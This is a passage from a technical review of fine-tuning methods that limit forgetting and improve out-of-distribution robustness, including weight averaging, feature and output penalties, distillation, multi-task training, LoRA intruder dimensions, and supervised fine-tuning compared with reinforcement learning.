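| One fine-tuned model | 13.13 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of 2 | 9.19 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of 5 | 5.63 | 80.5 | 48.5 |
| Average of 50 | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |
| 2 models mixed with θ₀ | 7.62 | 80.3 | 50.4 |
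| 3 models mixed with θ₀ | 6.49 | 80.4 | 50.2 |

When θ₀ is left out of the average, accuracy on ImageNet and under shift rises as the weights approach the centre of the fine-tuned weights. Even random weights drawn around the centre did about as well as fine-tuned models at the same distance. But reaching the centre adds only 2.5 points under shift, and averaging two fine-tuned models with θ₀ gives higher accuracy under shift than the centre does, even though the result is still 7.62 away from the centre. Moving back towards θ₀ therefore seems to improve accuracy under shift by more than just cancelling the random part of fine-tuning.

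Jang and colleagues' maps of the test error support this. For each of the five shifted datasets, the point with the lowest error was on the line between θ₀ and the centre. For ImageNet-V2, it was close to the best point for ImageNet, but for harsher shifts such as ImageNet-A, it was much closer to θ₀. The best averaging ratio therefore depends on the shift.

The resulting method, Model Stock, trains two models in parallel and merges them with θ₀ at the end of every epoch. With ViT-B/32, it reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 51.0% under distribution shift, compared with 78.4% and 47.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. A soup of 48 models reached 79.8% and 52.1% but required 24 times as much training compute as Model Stock.

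With ViT-B/16, Model Stock reached 84.1% on ImageNet and averaged 62.4% over four shifts (all but ObjectNet). Wortsman and colleagues' equal mixture for the same CLIP model reached 81.7% and 64.4%. The training recipes differ, but the calculated ratio seems to favour ID accuracy more than α = 0.5 does.

### Robot policies

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies weight averaging to robot policies, which are models that choose a robot's actions, here from camera images and a written instruction. A policy pre-trained on many tasks can be fine-tuned on human demonstrations of a new task, but people often have fewer than 100 demonstrations, usually recorded in a single place. The fine-tuned policy may then fail when someone moves the camera or uses a different plate.

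The physical experiments used a seven-joint robot arm and a policy called π₀-FAST-DROID. The two tasks were wiping a whiteboard, with 50 demonstrations, and putting a plate in a dish rack, with 100. The OOD tests changed the background, the objects and the camera position. Three simulated tasks, such as putting two mugs on two plates, had about 45 demonstrations each. Their OOD tests moved the objects, added distracting ones or changed the background.

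Yadav and colleagues compared averaging with five alternatives:

- fine-tuning every weight on the new demonstrations;
- fine-tuning on a mixture of new demonstrations and pre-training data (co-fine-tuning);
- LoRA;
- freezing the language-model part of the policy;
- training on the demonstrations without robot pre-training.

The researchers chose α using one OOD scene and tested on two others. On the physical robot, the conventional fine-tuning methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in the original setting but only 30% to 50% of the time in the OOD scenes. The averaged policies scored above 60% OOD on the plate task and close to 80% on the whiteboard task, where their ID score was about the same. The averaged policies also did as well as the pre-trained policy on 44 other tasks, so averaging prevented forgetting too.

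These percentages include partial credit, so picking up the eraser, for example, earns 20% of a full success on the whiteboard task. Each evaluation had only ten trials. If these were all-or-nothing and the true success rate were 50%, the standard error would be 16 points, though partial credit should reduce that somewhat. The gap on the whiteboard task is large enough to be convincing, but smaller differences between methods are weak evidence. Averaging also had an advantage because Yadav and colleagues used an OOD scene to choose α, although they tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the physical robot.

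Averaging the weights of a co-fine-tuned policy with the original weights usually worked best. Co-fine-tuning alone almost always preserved the old tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning, but it did not always improve out-of-distribution success on the new task. Replaying pre-training data had the same limitation in Andreassen and colleagues' image classifiers.

Lowering the learning rate did not give the same benefits as averaging. On the simulated mug task, smaller learning rates preserved more of the old abilities but reduced OOD success, possibly because the policy hadn't learned the task well enough. Yadav and colleagues also compared the direction in which the weights moved every 100 steps and found that the path of fine-tuning bends a lot. The averaged weights are on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights, so they differ from any checkpoint that early stopping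 could produce.

Yadav and colleagues repeated the plate task with three starting policies, pre-trained on 20,000 robot recordings, on about 76,000, and on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. Averaging raised ID success by similar amounts in each case, but it raised OOD success much more when the policy had been pre-trained on more data. The gains were also smaller in simulation, where the starting policy was pre-trained on only 5,300 recordings. This fits the view that averaging restores abilities the pre-trained model already had.

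The pre-trained policy did not need to be good at the new task for averaging to help. In simulation, mixtures with too much weight on it almost never succeeded, and the best α was between 0.7 and 0.9. Averaging only the language-model weights, while keeping the fine-tuned vision and action weights, worked about as well as averaging all the weights.

When the averaged policies failed, they usually completed part of the task. In one case the arm dropped the eraser on the whiteboard instead of wiping with it, and in another it kept trying to pick up a plate until time ran out. Yadav and colleagues say they don't fully understand why averaging works. They suggest, as Model Stock does, that averaging finds a more central point in a region of low error.

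### Language and speech models

People who fine-tune language models also merge them with their base versions to recover lost skills, such as following instructions. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this as common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging. Results from 2026 are mixed, and most concern forgetting.

*CapTrack* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on legal instructions and merged it with the original in various proportions. It compared plain interpolation with three methods that discard some of the weight changes before merging. The paper concludes that these general-purpose methods are unlikely to reduce forgetting without also limiting what the model learns. Merging here traded some of the new learning for less forgetting, whereas with CLIP the averaged model could outperform both the original and the fine-tuned model.

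Fine-tuning barely lowered the average score of a much smaller language model, with 135 million weights, so merging had little to recover. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports an average score over six tasks of 41.41% for the base model, 41.37% after fine-tuning and 41.50% for the best of four mixtures. The paper acknowledges that the mixture's gain is too small to show a general benefit.

In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), averaging did not help a speech recogniser fine-tuned on Turkish. The error rate on the main test rose steadily as the base model was given more weight in the average. On a second Turkish test set, the averaged model's error rate was 8.71%, between the 7.95% and 9.18% of the two models averaged.

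Models that match images or video with text gave better results. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP-type model on 200 kinds of bird. Its accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.1% on those birds but fell from 82.9% to 71.6% on a separate set of birds. An equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights scored 91.5% on the first set and 82.3% on the second, so it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without doing worse on the target task.

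*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) tested averaging on a Qwen model fine-tuned to find videos from descriptions in which timing matters. The model kept more of its general search ability when its outputs stayed closer to the base model's. Adding a term to the training loss to keep the outputs close gave the same balance of old and new abilities as averaging, in a single run and without having to choose α.

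## Keeping features or outputs close instead of weights

In the single-unit example, moving the weights a long way, from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), left the output unchanged. If the aim is to keep the pre-trained model's behaviour, fine-tuning can penalise changes in the network's features or outputs instead of changes in its weights. Each such penalty compares two results for the same input, one from the current weights θ and one from a frozen copy of θ₀.

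### A penalty on changes in features

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, call their version LDIFS, for "ℓ₂ distance in feature space". It minimises

L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ; θ) − Φ(xᵢ; θ₀)‖²,

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss and the xᵢ are the fine-tuning images. Φ joins the features from several layers into one long vector. Penalising the last layer alone did little to reduce forgetting. Because LDIFS includes inner layers, it would still resist the move to (10, 0.1), which makes the hidden unit's signal ten times larger. A penalty on the output alone would not.

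Mukhoti and colleagues first compared six existing methods by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on each of ten datasets, including cars, textures, traffic signs, satellite images, digits and ImageNet. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear probe on each of the other datasets before and after fine-tuning and took the change in its accuracy. They preferred this to zero-shot accuracy because fine-tuned image features may stop matching CLIP's caption vectors even if they still separate the classes.

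Two of the six methods are versions of FLYP ("fine-tune like you pre-train"), which turns class labels into captions and trains the text network as well as the image network. These are averages over the ten fine-tuning tasks:

| Method | Accuracy on the fine-tuning task | Change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 92.2 | −5.1 |
| Fine-tuning from the caption head | 91.9 | −4.4 |
| FLYP with a classification loss | 91.7 | −3.9 |
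| LP-FT | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| L2-SP from the caption head | 90.8 | −1.6 |
| L2-SP from a probed head | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| LDIFS from the caption head | 92.0 | +0.5 |
| LDIFS from a probed head | 91.7 | +0.9 |

L2-SP caused the least forgetting of the existing methods but lost about a point on the fine-tuning task. LDIFS caused even less forgetting and lost almost nothing on the task. With a probed head, its advantage over L2-SP was only 0.6 points. About nine tenths of that came from three of the ten fine-tuning datasets (one of satellite images and two of digits), and L2-SP did better on cars.

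LDIFS ended farther from θ₀ than L2-SP in weights but closer in features, and it forgot less. The methods with no penalty ended farther away in weights than both and forgot more. Weight distance therefore separates the methods that forget a lot from those that forget little, but it ranks LDIFS and L2-SP in the wrong order.

Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and LDIFS with a probed head caused the least forgetting in all nine. For CLIP's ResNet-50, the average change on five other datasets was −3.4 points with LP-FT, −1.5 with L2-SP and −0.1 with LDIFS. With every method, larger models forgot less than smaller ones of the same type.

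All of these results are about forgetting. Linear probing also trains a new head for each dataset, so it shows whether the features still contain the information, not whether a model fine-tuned on photographs would classify sketches correctly with its existing head.

### Keeping neighbours together

Keeping every feature vector in place may be stricter than necessary. If fine-tuning rotated the whole feature space, every vector would move, but the distances between them would stay the same, and a new linear head could undo the rotation.

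Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, penalise changes in these neighbourhoods instead. For each image i in a batch, the method finds the K images whose pre-trained features are most similar to its own. It then adds a loss on the current features z:

(1/(B − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} log(1 + exp(w_ij · (b − cos(z_i, z_j)/τ))),

where B is the batch size and b and τ are learned numbers. The weight w_ij is the pre-trained similarity of the two images if they are neighbours, and minus that similarity if they are not. Minimising the loss pulls neighbours together and pushes other images apart, regardless of their labels.

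Each batch contains four images from each of 16 similar classes, and K is greater than four, so every neighbourhood includes more than one class. In one example, the neighbours are white dogs of two breeds. Ordinary fine-tuning on breed labels does not train the model to keep representing colour, which another task might need.

The "proxies" in the method's name are synthetic feature vectors. A small network generates them from the real feature vectors to make up for a lack of variety in the fine-tuning data.

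On the same ten tasks, the average change on other datasets was +1.4 points without proxies and +1.5 with them, compared with +0.9 for LDIFS. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task was 91.9% without proxies and 91.8% with them. Huang and colleagues' figures for the older methods match the earlier paper's exactly, so they probably did not rerun those methods.

When they fine-tuned on satellite images, their method moved the features farther than LDIFS did but forgot less. A distance that compares the two sets of features as whole distributions, instead of image by image, correctly ranked the methods by how much they forgot. This result comes from one dataset, but it suggests that feature distance has a milder version of weight distance's problem.

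The loss depends only on angles between the current features, so it doesn't penalize rotating them all together. A linear probe wouldn't reveal such a rotation, but CLIP's caption head would stop working. Proxy-FDA also helped when CLIP kept using captions. Huang and colleagues tested it with CoOp, which learns the wording of the caption (as a set of vectors) from 16 images per class. CoOp alone lowered accuracy on classes absent from the training data by 11.0 points, and adding Proxy-FDA reduced that drop to 0.6 points.

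### Distillation from the original model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To preserve a pre-trained model's behavior during fine-tuning, one can use the frozen original as the teacher and add the mismatch between the two models' outputs to the training loss.

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, analysed this for a simplified CLIP with a linear image network W and a frozen text network. Let the columns of X be the fine-tuning images and Y the outputs that their captions call for. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises ½‖WX − Y‖², and distillation adds (λ/2)‖WX − W₀X‖². One can rewrite their solution as

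W = (1 − α)W₀ + αW_FT, with α = 1/(1 + λ),

where W_FT is the result of ordinary fine-tuning. In this model, distillation is therefore exactly the same as averaging the fine-tuned and original weights, and λ = 1 gives the equal mixture.

L2-SP gives a different result because, as in the quadratic bowl, it hardly restrains movement in the steep directions. Distillation, like averaging, reduces movement by the same proportion in every direction that the data affect, which may explain why both do better than L2-SP. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* found that an output penalty and averaging gave the same balance of old and new abilities, which is also consistent with the equivalence between distillation and averaging.

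Another explanation in the paper is that distillation leaves the weights unchanged in directions outside the fine-tuning data, while L2-SP blends them in all directions. The paper's formulas don't support this contrast, because ordinary fine-tuning, L2-SP and distillation all give Wu = W₀u for any input u orthogonal to all the fine-tuning images.

The results of a small experiment with nonlinear networks matched the predicted ranking. The researchers trained a model to match handwritten digits with text, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colour nearly always indicated whether they were below five. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. The forgetting rate, as the paper defines it, was 37.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, 13.6% for L2-SP and 1.8% for distillation.

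### A teacher that moves

A frozen teacher also limits how well the student fits the new task, because the solution always stays a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the way back towards W₀. Some methods therefore update the teacher as the student trains. CaRot (2024), for example, uses an exponential moving average of the student's weights as the teacher.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues point out that this teacher converges to the student. Once the student settles, the gap between the two is multiplied by a constant factor at each step. If that factor is 0.999, less than 1% of the gap is left after 5,000 steps, so the teacher no longer constrains the student. During their fine-tuning on ImageNet, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs fell steadily. CaRot avoids rapid convergence by updating its teacher only occasionally, such as every 500 steps.

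TRACER's teacher is a weighted average of all the student's weights so far, including θ₀. Weights from a fraction τ of the way through training get an averaging coefficient proportional to 1/√(τ(1 − τ)), which is largest near the beginning and end. By the end, the first tenth of training makes up about 20% of the teacher. The KL divergence between teacher and student stayed higher and steadier than with the exponential average. TRACER's OOD accuracy was about the same whether the teacher was updated every step or every 2,500 steps.

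These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, with the average over four shifts (all but ObjectNet):

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Distillation from θ₀ | 82.1 | 59.6 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 |

Distillation from the frozen original model recovered only 2.5 points. Wortsman and colleagues reached 64.4% on the same shifts with the same CLIP model by using an equal mixture of weights, so the equivalence between distillation and averaging doesn't hold in these runs.

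TRACER did 5.9 points better than distillation from θ₀, and the paper attributes the gain to the teacher. But TRACER also uses CLIP's image-caption loss and combines four kinds of distillation, whereas the baseline seems to be ordinary distillation. CaRot is a closer comparison because it also has a moving teacher and an image-caption loss. Over all five shifts, TRACER's lead over CaRot was 1.5 points with ViT-B/16, 1.2 with ViT-L/14, and zero with a ResNet-50. Preventing the collapse therefore seems to help somewhat, but probably accounts for only a small part of the 5.9 points.

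The linear theory doesn't explain TRACER's gain either. The paper proves that, in the directions the data cover, a student with this teacher eventually reaches the best solution for the new task. In the other directions, the weights stay at W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning ends at the same weights, so the gain must come from the limited length of training or from something outside the linear model.

### How close the features need to be

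A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view of which features change. It is a small network that rewrites a feature vector r as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction stands for a recognisable concept, such as "ladder" or "red paint". *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* trains one on the original CLIP's image features, freezes it and uses it to restrict fine-tuning. The method is called SAE-FT, and its penalty is

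λ₁‖Δr − W_dΔs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) Σ_k (1 − m_k)|s_k|.

Here Δr is the change in an image's features, s lists the strength of each of p concepts in the fine-tuned model, Δs is the change in those strengths, and W_d converts strengths back into features. The first term penalizes feature changes that the known concepts can't express. In the second term, m_k is 1 if concept k was already active for that image and 0 otherwise, so the term penalizes adding concepts but not changing the strength of existing ones. In one example, zero-shot CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. The fine-tuned model kept both concepts but made "pirate ship" the stronger one.

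SAE-FT reached 82.9% on ImageNet and 64.6% on average over the same four shifts. The paper's "L₂" baseline did almost as well, with 82.8% and 64.5%. This baseline penalises ‖Δr‖², the squared change in the final image features, which makes it a single-layer version of LDIFS rather than L2-SP. Its success isn't evidence for keeping *weights* close. The feature penalty gained 5.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning under shift, while L2-SP gained 0.3 in the TRACER experiments with the same CLIP model. The training recipes differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

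Penalising only the last layer worked well here, although Mukhoti and colleagues found it ineffective against forgetting. The measures and settings differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The paper also measured how similar each model's features were to the original model's, using CKA and concept overlap. CKA is a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale, with 1 meaning identical. Concept overlap is the share of the original model's active concepts that remain active.

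| Method | CKA with zero-shot CLIP | Concept overlap | Average of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% | 59.1 |
| Averaged weights | 0.83 | 43% | 64.4 |
| Penalty on final features | 1.00 | 67% | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 78% | 64.6 |

(The accuracies in the first two rows come from earlier papers, so they may not belong to exactly the same models as the similarity scores.)

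Averaging the weights changed the features much more than either penalty did, yet OOD accuracy was nearly the same. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the features most and had the lowest OOD accuracy. Some similarity to the original features seems to help, but beyond a certain point, more similarity helps little on these test sets.

The choice of concepts mattered more on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP performs poorly. The penalty on final features slightly lowered the OOD score, from 35.6 to 34.7, while SAE-FT raised it to 38.1. SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 points between runs, so this evidence is suggestive at best. On FMoW, the two penalties gave the same scores and beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.6 points OOD.

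### Closeness only on the inputs one has

L2-SP limits how much a model's features and outputs can change on every input, though often loosely. Penalties on features or outputs apply only to the inputs where they are computed, usually the fine-tuning images. A large network's weights can change in many ways that hardly affect its outputs on those images. An output penalty would barely penalize such changes, even if they made the model much less accurate on sketches.

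In practice, the protection often extends beyond the fine-tuning images. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a model on satellite images with LDIFS, its features for CIFAR images and traffic signs also stayed close to the original ones. One likely reason is that the classification loss and the penalty use the same images, so neither pushes the weights in directions that don't affect those images. But this doesn't guarantee that the features for sketches will stay close too.

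Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, try to cover more inputs by simulating OOD data. They distort each fine-tuning image xᵢ with random augmentations (such as rotations and colour changes) to get x̃ᵢ, and add two terms to the classification loss:

λ₁ · (1/N) Σᵢ |f(x̃ᵢ; θ) − f(x̃ᵢ; θ₀)|² + λ₂ · (1/N) Σᵢ KL(f(xᵢ; θ) ‖ f(x̃ᵢ; θ)).

The first term keeps the model's outputs on distorted images close to the original model's. The second trains the fine-tuned model to give the same answer for an image and its distorted version, and it doesn't involve θ₀.

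The FRR-FT paper compares its method with older ones on three CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Output penalties are represented in this comparison by Lipsum-FT, which preserves each image's similarity scores with random pieces of text.

| Method (ImageNet / average of four shifts) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.3 / 49.8 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.2 / 45.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
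| L2-SP (weights) | 77.6 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| LDIFS (features) | 77.3 / 50.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
| Lipsum-FT (outputs) | 76.3 / 45.3 | 81.4 / 54.6 | 76.0 / 41.8 |
| FRR-FT | 79.0 / 52.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that preserving weights, features or logits (class scores) doesn't reliably help across architectures. LDIFS, for example, gained 5 to 6 points on out-of-distribution data with the two vision transformers but nothing with the ResNet. FRR-FT was the only method in their comparison to beat zero-shot CLIP under shift on all three models.

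Hyperparameter tuning may explain part of this pattern. In this table, L2-SP with ViT-B/16 gained 8 points OOD but lost 6 points on ImageNet. In the TRACER experiments, it changed neither score by more than 0.3 points, so the penalty must have been much weaker there. The TRACER paper also reports 62.7% for Lipsum-FT on the same shifts with the same CLIP model, 8 points higher than in this table. The older methods may therefore be more reliable than they look in this table.

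FRR-FT also does more than stay close to θ₀. With ViT-B/32, the consistency term alone raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%. The term that refers to the original model brought it back to about the zero-shot level, 49.8%, and the two terms together raised it to 52.2%.

The method also helped on iWildCam's new camera locations, although random distortions can't reproduce a change of location, or a change of style such as from photographs to paintings. With ViT-B/16, its OOD score was 39.3, compared with 34.4 for LDIFS and 22.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The 22.3 is a weak baseline, since the sparse-autoencoder paper reports 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model.

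### Molecules, and features that move more out of distribution

When some of the pre-training data are available, a model can keep training on its old task while it learns the new one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, did this with a network that had learned to predict the energies of atomic structures and the forces on their atoms. They fine-tuned it to predict eight properties of small organic molecules, one at a time. The out-of-distribution test for each property was the 10% of molecules with the rarest values, mostly very high or very low ones.

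This table shows how much each method reduced the error compared with training the same network from scratch, averaged over the eight properties:

| Method | Error reduction, ID | Error reduction, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Frozen features | −37% | 7.8% |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 17.3% | 17.1% |

Multi-task fine-tuning kept nearly all of the in-distribution gain and tripled the out-of-distribution gain. But replaying old data did not make Andreassen and colleagues' image classifiers more robust, so the benefit depends on the setting.

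Zhang and colleagues then measured how far the features had drifted from the pre-trained ones for one of the properties. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 3.75 on ID molecules and 6.54 on OOD molecules. Multi-task fine-tuning reduced the drift to 1.49 and 1.97, respectively. In a second pre-trained network, ordinary fine-tuning also moved the features more on OOD molecules (8.58) than on ID molecules (7.12).

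This result could still be consistent with the feature distortion theory, even though the theory predicts that ID features move most. Kumar and colleagues, who found that pattern in most of their image datasets, measured how far each image's own features moved. The molecular study instead used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement that turns one cloud of points into the other, regardless of which point ends up where. If two atoms swap places in feature space, both have moved but the Wasserstein distance is zero. ID features could therefore have moved more than 3.75 on average, and possibly more than OOD features.

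The kind of shift may also matter. In the two-input linear example, fine-tuning moved the feature of the training input (1, 0) by 0.425 and did not move the feature of (0, 1). It moved the feature of (3, 0), a more extreme input in the same direction as the training input, by 1.275, three times as far. The theory predicts little movement for inputs unlike the training data, but not for more extreme versions of the training inputs. Molecules with unusually high or low values of a property could well be of the second kind, though the study did not test this.

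Smaller drift from the pre-trained features went with better OOD accuracy in these experiments, but it can't fully explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on both tasks together from random weights, with no pre-trained features to preserve. For the three properties they tested, its OOD error was 10.6% higher than with full multi-task fine-tuning but still lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, so learning about energies and forces apparently helps in itself.

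The auxiliary data also had to suit the new task. The main experiments used energies and forces for organic molecules. Replacing them with data on inorganic materials, catalysts or metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals) raised OOD error by 18% to 22% but hardly changed ID error, so ID tests would not have revealed the problem. With the inorganic materials and the metal-organic frameworks, the model did worse OOD than after ordinary fine-tuning. All three datasets came from the network's own pre-training collection, so continuing to train on pre-training data can hurt OOD performance if the data are very different from the inputs the model will be used on.

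## Evidence from language models

Most studies of fine-tuned language models measure forgetting, for example by checking whether a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems still writes code and follows instructions as well as before. Fewer measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the fine-tuning task. Some papers use "out-of-distribution" to mean performance on unrelated tasks, so readers have to check what each paper tested.

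LP-FT with RoBERTa and Selective Projection Decay with PaliGemma each gained only about a point in the same-task comparisons described earlier. The differences in forgetting are much larger.

In 2020, Lee, Cho and Kang introduced Mixout, an early method for keeping a language model's weights close to their pre-trained values during fine-tuning. At each training step, Mixout resets randomly chosen weights to their pre-trained values and rescales the result so that each weight's average stays the same. For example, if a weight started at 2 and has reached 3, a reset probability of one half means the network uses either 2 or 4 at each step. Weights that have moved further fluctuate more, which discourages movement where the loss is sensitive to these fluctuations. Lee, Cho and Kang found that Mixout made fine-tuning BERT on small datasets more reliable and raised its average accuracy, but they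 measured this on in-distribution data.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA changes a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + (α/r)·BA, where B and A are learned factors, r is the rank of their product and α is a fixed scale. This limits the rank of the change, but not its size.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on RoBERTa, fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and on LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics or code. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on a sample of pre-training text for RoBERTa, and as the drop in average score on three unrelated tests of common sense and science for LLaMA2.

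LoRA forgot less with both models. With RoBERTa, the two methods reached equivalent accuracy on the new tasks, so LoRA's advantage there wasn't merely a result of learning less.

Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning depends on the settings. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate on one of the RoBERTa tasks, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at large rates. Fixing α at 8, instead of the more common choice of twice the rank, also increased forgetting without changing accuracy on the new task. As with CLIP's learning rates, the damage could not be detected from accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

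### Intruder dimensions

To see what LoRA had changed, Shuttleworth and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each part takes the component of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ and produces an output along uᵢ. The parts with the largest singular values have the most influence. An intruder dimension is an output direction uⱼ of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original ones:

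maxᵢ cos(uⱼ, uᵢ⁰) < ε,

where the uᵢ⁰ are the output directions of W₀ and ε is a chosen threshold. It may seem impossible for a direction to differ from all of the originals when these already span the whole space. But in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of RoBERTa's layers, a vector that is spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 0.036 with each one.

Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the ten strongest directions of a matrix. LoRA produced many, and in LLaMA2 it did so at ranks up to at least 256. LLaMA2 fine-tuned on mathematics with a rank of 2,048 had none. In the learning-rate experiment, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. The correlation was weaker for LLaMA2, at 0.59. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruders and accuracy on the new task.

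Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruders cause forgetting. In each matrix they found the strongest intruder and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ, leaving everything else alone:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Here ΔW is the whole change that fine-tuning made. With λ = 0.3, a LLaMA2 model fine-tuned on mathematics forgot a third less and lost 0.1% of its test accuracy. With λ = 0.7, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions also forgot a third less, with no change in accuracy. Raising λ above 1 made forgetting worse. As a control, scaling down pre-trained directions with similar singular values increased forgetting.

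This is better evidence than a correlation, because the intervention changes one direction per matrix in a finished model. It also resembles weight interpolation. An intruder is mostly absent from W₀, so shrinking it probably moves the weights back towards θ₀, but along a single direction instead of all of them. This can remove a third of the damage while barely reducing performance on the new task, which fits the CLIP evidence that the direction the weights move in matters as well as the distance.

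When RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, most of all at low ranks. After each task, the researchers merged the LoRA matrices into the model and started new ones. Each task added its own intruder dimensions.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a language model learns to reproduce fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much forgetting SFT and RL cause when both reach the same performance on the new task.

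The experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, trained on three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also used OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion weights, trained to pick up a can in simulation. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, the example answers came from stronger language models.

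The researchers measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they used opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

As performance on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Larger models had the same problem. In SFT on chemistry, none of the Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, reached high accuracy without getting worse at the old tasks.

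### What predicts forgetting in a small network

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor of forgetting in a three-layer network. They pre-trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, any answer with the same parity as the digit shown counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. This mimics language tasks, where many answers can be equally good.

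They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured forgetting on clothing. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random and odd digits 1 or 5 at random. RL rewarded any even answer for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd one. Using about 500 trained networks or checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic curve predicting forgetting from each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

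| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, squared changes scaled by importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Hidden features, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
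| Hidden features, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |

If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to input x, and π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's probability, the best predictor was the average over new-task inputs of

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)].

This measure is large when the fine-tuned model assigns almost no probability to an answer that the original model often gave. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks, so it is convenient for large models whose pre-training data are private.

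The measures of weight change did much worse. Some networks moved far from their starting weights without forgetting, and others forgot after small movements. The table doesn't include the plain Euclidean distance ‖θ − θ₀‖, but there is little reason to expect it to do far better than the three related measures. Distances between features were no better than distances between weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues also checked an earlier suggestion that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. They found that so few weights changed because their training stored them in a 16-bit format, in which very small updates are lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, RL performed identically but changed weights throughout the network.

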